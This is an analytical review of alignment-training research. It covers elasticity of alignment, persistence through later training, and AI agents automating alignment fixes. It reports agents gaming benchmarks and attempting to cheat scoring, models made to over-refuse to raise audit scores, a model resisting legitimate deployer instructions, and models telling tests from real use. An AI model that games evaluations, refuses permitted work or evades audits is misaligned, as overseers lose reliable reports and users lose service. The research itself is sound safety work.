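Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general reason why the effects of small datasets might not last. Since predictable text takes fewer bits to store, they treat training as the joint compression of a large dataset $D_1$, such as pretraining text, a small one $D_2$, such as alignment data, and an even smaller one $D_3$ that comes later. Let $k=|D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l=|D_3|/|D_2|$, and let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses the first two datasets. Their theorem states that

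$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "proportional, up to a bounded factor". They conclude that further training harms the model's fit to the alignment data about $k$ times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two connected springs, where the same force stretches the weaker one further. They call the tendency elasticity.

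For Olmo 3's main pretraining stage and its post-training, $k$ is about 132. If further training raised the model's loss on pretraining text by 0.001 bits per token, it would raise the loss on post-training text by about 0.13 bits per token, ignoring the unknown factor. For an alignment dataset of 3 million tokens, $k$ would be about 2 million, so further training could erase the alignment completely while raising the loss on pretraining text too little to measure.

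The proof does not support this conclusion, however. Let $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ be the frequency of a response in each dataset relative to the average response, and treat them as independent, as the paper does. Apart from constants, the measure for dataset $j$ is

$$\gamma_j = \mathbb{E}\left[X_j\log\frac{kX_1+X_2+lX_3}{k+1+l}\right]$$

and by the paper's own definition a higher value means better compression. At $l=0$, its slope for the first two datasets is

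$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{X_j}{kX_1+X_2}\right]-\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Since $kX_1/(kX_1+X_2)$ and $X_2/(kX_1+X_2)$ add up to 1, the slope for the small dataset is $-k$ times the slope for the large one. In this model, a little unrelated text makes the fit to the large dataset slightly worse and the fit to the small one better. Ji and colleagues get the factor $k$ right, but they drop a term as large as their result, so they get two positive slopes and interpret both as damage. The formula also treats the three datasets as a single mixture, while a real model trains on them one after another.

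The case for elasticity therefore rests on the experiments. In one set, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during SFT and trained each on the responses of the others. In all 27 comparisons, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses gave a lower loss than the reverse. They take this to mean that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A lower loss could also mean that the earlier checkpoint's text was more predictable.

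The second set of experiments is more convincing. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones, and measured how often the models continued a review positively. Models trained on more positive reviews started with a higher rate of positive continuations, but their rate fell faster and ended lower. The fall was steep at first and then levelled off. It was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining, and the pattern was similar for safe and unsafe answers and with DPO. When the negative reviews came first, the models changed back just as readily, so a fast repair like the one in GPT-4o would also fit the idea. Ji and colleagues warn that if a little training can reverse alignment, safeguards would be easier to remove from models with public weights.

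These results don't fit the theorem very well. A larger alignment dataset means a smaller $k$, so it should have made the models more stable. The negative reviews also trained the models to do the opposite of what the positive ones had taught, so the fall doesn't show that a model returns to its pretraining behaviour by itself. A better test would use later data unrelated to the behaviour being tested.

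### When later training is unrelated

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) come close to such a test in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on a similar number of questions and answers. They then trained both copies on ordinary instruction data. The table shows both models' scores on 26 questions about animal welfare.

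| Ordinary examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage shrank from 36 points to 6 after 2,500 examples and was gone after 5,000. The second column doesn't fall steadily, because ordinary instruction data also seems to improve scores on this test. The comparison between formats is uneven because the documents contained far more text. Even so, the advantage fell quickly and then changed little, roughly as Ji and colleagues would predict.

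Tice and colleagues got the opposite result, as the effect of their documents about well-behaved AIs survived training on more than two million later conversations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh, who started from a finished chat model, suggest that the order of training explains the difference. But when they started from a base model in another experiment, ordinary SFT still removed much of the gain. The amount of text seems a more likely explanation, since Tice and colleagues used at least a hundred times as much. The content of the later data also matters. In the trading experiment by Baines and colleagues, 164 contrary examples did more damage than thousands of neutral ones.

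The type of training may also matter. In the experiment that started from a base model, RL for general helpfulness did not reduce compassion, which agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that RL disturbs a model less than SFT. The benefits of document training lasted through RL for harmlessness at Anthropic but mostly faded during RL for reasoning at OpenAI. Researchers have also tried preference training and training on a narrow subject, chemistry, but they have rarely combined several kinds of later training as a company would.

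### Making alignment last

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to build in more resistance from the start. They wrote synthetic conversations that test 15 traits, such as honesty and openness to correction, in 12 fields including health and law. These made up 5% of the data in an otherwise ordinary RL run. The model improved on 44 of 53 independently built alignment tests. When they rewarded only general helpfulness on the same conversations, the model showed no significant improvement on the ten tests they checked, so the reward mattered more than the topics.

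They then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice and compared it with a model fine-tuned on the same advice but without RL. The table shows how far each model's scores fell on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Test | Fall without RL | Fall after RL on good traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
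| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the one trained with RL on good traits kept most of its good behaviour elsewhere. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long RL run of any kind might have had this effect, because their comparison model had no such run. The RL also made the model slightly more cautious, raising refusals in everyday chats from 1.5% to 2.7%.

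Other work tries to protect alignment during later training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that even harmless data can weaken safety, and proposes choosing training examples by the changes they would make to the model. A simpler method is to mix in some of the old safety data, as Minder and colleagues did with their chemistry training. Repairing alignment may take less data than the original training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that earlier alignment leaves a trace even after a model's safe behaviour has weakened, so the model realigns faster.

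A model that is too easy to change in one respect can be too hard to change in another. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) reports that a model stuck to some of its safety decisions despite legitimate instructions from the company deploying it, and that fine-tuning sometimes made this resistance worse.

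## AI agents that design the training data

In the cases so far, people designed the datasets, even when a model wrote every example. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave that job to AI agents. The agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten common faults in small open models. They proposed training methods, prepared the data, ran the training and used the results to plan their next attempt. In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that such agents could outperform people at working out how a weak model can best supervise a stronger one.

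The agents in the new study proposed 1,601 methods, most of which used a few hundred to a few thousand training examples. The study is therefore also an unusually large collection of experiments with small alignment datasets.

### How an attempt worked

Four agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods. Five others then worked in parallel on a single fault for up to 48 hours, each repeating the same cycle:

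1. The agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, searches the web and ranks a few candidate methods.
2. It describes its first choice in a short paper, including the training objective and the construction of the data. It can't change this text after seeing the results.
3. A monitoring model reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark questions, or data written by the agent itself or by a larger model.
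4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the trained model, and the agent shares the result and its code with the others.

The agents knew which benchmarks would be used for evaluation but never saw the test questions. The third step prevented them from simply training the small model to copy a better-behaved one.

Three to five benchmarks determined the score for each fault. If the untrained model scores $s_0$ on a benchmark, the trained model scores $s$ and a perfect score is 1, the share of the gap that training closes is

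$$c = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

On one hallucination test, for instance, the untrained model scored 0.577. A method that raised this to 0.8 would close 53% of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares on all $n$ benchmarks:

$$G = (c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n)^{1/n}$$

Shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of about 0.42. If a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved, its overall score is zero, so an agent can't make up for a neglected benchmark by doing well on the others.

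### Results for the ten faults

The table gives the best result for each fault from the paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The last column is the median number of training examples across all the methods the agents proposed for that fault, not the size of the dataset that produced the best result.

| Fault | Model | Gap closed | Typical number of examples |
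|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5 2B | 96% | 1,000 |
| Deception | Gemma 2 2B | 82% | 430–470 |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5 2B | 79% | 1,490 |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% | 900 |
| Social bias | Olmo 3 7B | 60% | 300 |
| Privacy violations | Phi-4-mini | 57% | 350 |
| Power seeking | Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 430–470 |
| Hallucination | Llama 3.2 3B | 40% | 2,800 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 3 7B | 39% | 2,010 |
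| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5 2B | 26% | 430–470 |

These percentages don't rank the faults by difficulty, because the models and tests differ and the researchers chose the model with the most room to improve for each fault. Most of the figures are the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts, which makes them somewhat too high. The deception result seems solid, though, because Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the agents closed 85% of that gap on average over several runs.

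For each fault, Chen and colleagues also used a benchmark that was hidden from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. Some hidden tests differed more from the visible ones than others did. For power seeking, the hidden test consisted of new games from a benchmark the agents were already optimising for. For prompt injection, the visible tests used attacks on single texts, while the hidden test used attacks on an agent with tools.

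Even the prompt-injection test is easier to pass than it looks. In a separate experiment, a team of agents optimised for only one prompt-injection benchmark. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−12%). Chen and colleagues conclude that agents need several benchmarks to find methods that generalise. Yet the same method closed 69% of the gap on the hidden tool-use test, so a method can pass that test and still fail against other kinds of injection.

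They repeated the experiment with three teams, each optimising for a different jailbreak benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods made almost no difference on average to scores on benchmarks the teams hadn't seen.

The Petri audits are a more independent check. For each fault, the researchers picked the leading method with the best result on the hidden benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then held conversations of one, three and five turns with the trained model, and rated the model's worst behaviour in each from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every fault and at almost every length.

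In three-turn audits, training lowered the prompt-injection rating from 8.7 to 2.1, but the deception rating only from 7.5 to 5.7. If 1 is a perfect rating, training closed 86% of the gap for prompt injection and 28% for deception, even though the two had done about equally well on the benchmarks. Both ratings used the same harsh standard, the worst moment of a conversation.

A deception method from the middle of the leaderboard also did about as well as the winner in the audit (5.4 against 5.7). One from the bottom left the model more deceptive than no training did (8.1). The agents may therefore have made much of their later progress on deception by fitting the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the small models may already have been close to the best behaviour they could learn.

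The researchers also applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, such as Gemma 2 9B instead of 2B. The gains held on the hidden benchmarks and in most of the audits. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, so the results are only modest evidence about much larger models.

### The winning method for deception

The best method for deception has the cumbersome name Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing. Asked directly, Gemma 2 2B says that the capital of Australia is Canberra. But it may go along with a falsehood if the user offers a $200 tip for hearing what they want to hear, or asks it to continue a document which claims that the capital is Sydney. The model knows the fact, so the training only has to make it keep to what it knows. The agent built the data as follows:

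1. The model answers 280 ordinary questions from a public dataset, with no pressure. These answers become the training targets.
2. A program adds pressure to the questions, and the model learns to give its original answers anyway. Some examples keep the plain question, so that its normal answers stay the same.
3. The program takes a list of 50 simple facts, such as capitals and currencies, and makes false ones by shifting the answers along the list. It puts each false fact into a passage that the model has to continue truthfully. The model learns to write a fixed correction of three to five words, followed by its own true answer.
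4. The program puts the true version of each fact into an identical passage. Here the model learns to continue without a correction.
5. The model answers 44 questions, each with six different formatting instructions. The program keeps only the answers that follow the instruction.
6. The model's answers to 160 other ordinary requests complete the dataset.

This gave 2,000 to 2,600 examples. The agent then trained a small adapter on the model's attention layers, using SFT with a single pass through the data. It did not train the other layers because earlier research suggests that they store most of the factual knowledge.

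The fourth step is meant to keep the model from learning to contradict everything, which it could do if it saw only false statements. Tülu 3 learned to deny true premises in a similar way. Since the passages in steps 3 and 4 differ only in whether the fact is true, the model has to judge the fact itself. The fifth step is meant to keep the model from learning to ignore all text added to a question, a mistake similar to the one learned from SecAlign's first dataset.

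The design is sensible, but Chen and colleagues did not test the winning method with parts removed, so it isn't clear how much each part contributed. The audit gives some reason to doubt that the more elaborate parts mattered outside the benchmarks. The fifth step didn't fully work, since the trained model's score on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, still fell by about ten points.

### The comparison with human researchers

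The agents competed against 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and had each published on at least one of the faults. The researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea and worked under the same rules as the agents. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and trained each model three times.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. On jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best human idea. On sycophancy, the figures were 26% and 12%. The results were closer on deception, where the six human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average but the best of them did much better. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method outperformed that idea by 20%. Both methods centered on training the model to give its own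 honest answers under pressure.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents cost about $128 for 6.4 hours, excluding GPU costs. The human researchers earned $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is very uneven. The agents could try again after a failure, but the researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas. Under this scoring formula, one badly chosen setting can reduce a good idea's score to zero, and every human idea for reward hacking and social bias scored zero. A fairer comparison would give people the scores and several attempts, or count only each agent's first attempt.

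The researchers also gave 30 new teams of agents a human idea to start from, but these teams did no better than 30 others that chose their own direction. In a test on jailbreaks, a team of five agents started with a different human idea for each agent. Within about 20 attempts, the team was exploring no more widely than a team that had started from a single idea.

### Did the data matter?

Templates supplied some of the data in 94% of the methods, public datasets in 88%, and the model's own output in 74%. About half the methods used exactly these three sources. The 74% shows how often a small model can supply usable training answers for itself, but it may overstate how often the agents would have chosen self-generated data freely, because the ban on stronger teachers left them few other ways to get answers. In 56% of the methods, a program filtered the examples before training, for instance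 by checking whether several of the model's answers agreed. Matched pairs like those in the deception method appeared in 55%.

Methods with larger training sets did not generally score higher. For seven of the ten faults, the rank correlation between dataset size and score was between −0.12 and +0.11. The clearest exception was power seeking, where the highest-scoring tenth of methods used 530 examples on average and the lowest-scoring tenth used 286.

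These results suggest that an agent with a few hundred examples usually had better ways to improve its method than collecting more of them. They don't show that more data never helps. The higher-scoring methods differed from the others in many ways besides dataset size, and nobody tested a fixed method while gradually adding data. The 30-minute limit also excluded very large datasets.

For sycophancy, one such way was to change the training objective. Nearly all the sycophancy methods built on the recipe of Wei and colleagues, but with the model's own answers as targets. Chen and colleagues repeated the search three times with restrictions on what the agents could do:

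| What the agents could use | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| SFT on public data only | 6.0% |
| SFT on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| SFT on any permitted data, plus matching a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

The third row allows a form of consistency training in which the model is trained to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. The copy's prompt might, for example, leave out the user's opinion. These probabilities contain much more information than a single written answer. The winner in the last row also adjusted the copy's internal state to make it less sycophantic before training the model to match it.

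The scoring formula exaggerates the contrast because it uses a geometric mean. With SFT on any permitted data, the best method closed 37% of the gap on a benchmark about giving feedback but only 1.1% on one about social sycophancy, which pulled the mean down. Each row also comes from a single search on the same 2-billion-parameter model, with no test on the hidden benchmark or in audits. The best method for deception used plain SFT and closed 82% of the gap, so the need for a special objective may be specific to sycophancy.

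### A capability check that only catches large losses

The agents had to preserve the model's general ability, which the researchers measured with 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval. The researchers rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. Chen and colleagues calculate that a score could drop by 11 to 13 points before a method was rejected, and they say the check therefore rules out a collapse in ability but could miss a smaller loss.

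The IFEval score fell for all ten winning methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. The GSM8K score fell by 10 points for reward hacking and 5 for social bias. MMLU scores stayed the same or rose for eight of the ten.

All ten IFEval scores dropped. No drop was large enough to fail the check, but a drop in every case is unlikely to be due to chance. If training had no effect and the results were independent, this would happen about once in a thousand times. The results aren't fully independent, since they share prompts and some models, but the pattern is still strong. The check is also more lenient than a standard significance test. With 200 prompts and scores near 70%, two intervals stop overlapping after a drop of about 13 points, whereas a standard test would detect a drop of about 9. Some of the accepted drops would probably have failed that test.

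The paper's first version said that the winning methods preserved general capability, and the current version says they "largely" preserved it. Anthropic's summary overstates the result by saying that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities". The three benchmarks also leave out tool use, the ability that SecAlign degraded most.

### 2,400 examples for a much larger model

In these experiments, the agents were far more capable than the models they trained. A company that wants AI models to align their successors would need agents that can train models more capable than themselves. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable: it scored 158 on a general index of AI capabilities, and Sonnet 5 scored 156. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. Chen and colleagues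 scored the results with Petri audits that covered ten faults at once.

Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's score and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

The paper describes the examples only as coming from "simple templates and public datasets". In the experiments on small models, the answers in the templates came from the model being trained or from a rule, never from the agent. The same may be true of the larger test, but the paper does not confirm it. The paper also includes no sample of the data or breakdown by fault, so it is hard to judge how closely the examples resembled the audit conversations.

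Needing only 2,400 examples is less striking because the checkpoint had already been through supervised training that included alignment data. The new examples replaced only the training that came after that. The earlier training may well have taught the model most of the desired behaviour, with the 2,400 examples making it more reliable. Using the same examples to train a checkpoint with no earlier alignment training would be a useful comparison.

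Chen and colleagues note that Tülu 3 and Llama 2-Chat used between a hundred and a thousand times as much preference data. But those pipelines also had to make their models generally helpful, while Sonnet 5 only had to reduce ten faults. Anthropic calls the solution about 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but doesn't define efficiency. If it means the number of examples, the production procedure would have used about 36 million, presumably to teach a much wider range of conduct.

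The other main problem is that the winner was selected and evaluated with the same kind of audit. Suppose 50 datasets all had a true score of 60%, and random variation in the audit had a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring one would get about 64.5% on average. The released model had no such advantage, because it wasn't picked as the best of 50 on this audit. Sonnet 5 also revised its data in response to the scores, so the data may suit this particular auditor and judge. The paper reports results on a hidden benchmark for the small models but not for Opus, and it gives no separate capability scores for the trained checkpoint.

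The paper also leaves it a little unclear which faults the audit covered. It studies ten faults, but the appendix describing the audit lists a different set of ten. Both lists include deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty. Power seeking, reward hacking and prompt injection are only on the first, while the second has subjects such as self-harm and child safety. If the Opus audit used the second list, the result is little evidence of how the model behaves as an agent.

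### The temptation to refuse

The same appendix describes two week-long searches on open models, which show what happens when agents optimise for an audit. Most of the ten faults left little room for improvement, so an ordinary geometric mean would often have been zero. The researchers therefore used

$$\frac{m}{10}\times\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i\right)^{1/m}$$

where $m$ is the number of faults that improved and $c_1,\dots,c_m$ are the shares of the gap closed on those faults. If five faults improve by 40% each and the rest do not improve, the score is 20%.

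Teams of 12 agents reached 21.6% on the 32-billion-parameter GLM-4 and 38.7% on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They could have scored much higher by making the models refuse more. One version of GLM-4 scored 48.0% and beat the winner on nine of the ten faults, but the researchers rejected it because it also refused harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected versions of GLM-4, 69 had this problem, and the winner only just passed the check for it.

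The test on Opus had the same safeguard and a second one against models that mention being tested more often than before. The second would miss a model that recognised the audit and behaved better without mentioning it, and Anthropic has found that the internal activity of its recent models can largely distinguish tests from real use.

### Faults that no benchmark measures

Chen and colleagues chose faults that benchmarks can measure, so that they could judge methods by test scores rather than by a person's opinion. They point out that new or rare faults may have no benchmark, which would leave the agents with nothing to optimise. They also did not test whether the gains survive a long round of RL on other tasks. The benefits of OpenAI's aligned documents mostly faded during that kind of training.

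*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents could make systematic mistakes in research that is hard to check, and that neither people nor other agents would notice. Developers would then be confident in a model that was not aligned. Benchmarks reduce this risk but don't remove it, since a method that targets deception can close 82% of the gap on benchmarks but only 28% in an audit.

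Agents can also exploit a score deliberately. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of the runs, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result. Checking such work by hand is difficult. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, researchers at Arcadia Impact describe three projects in which each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes, full of jargon. People who read the logs often misunderstood what the agents had done.
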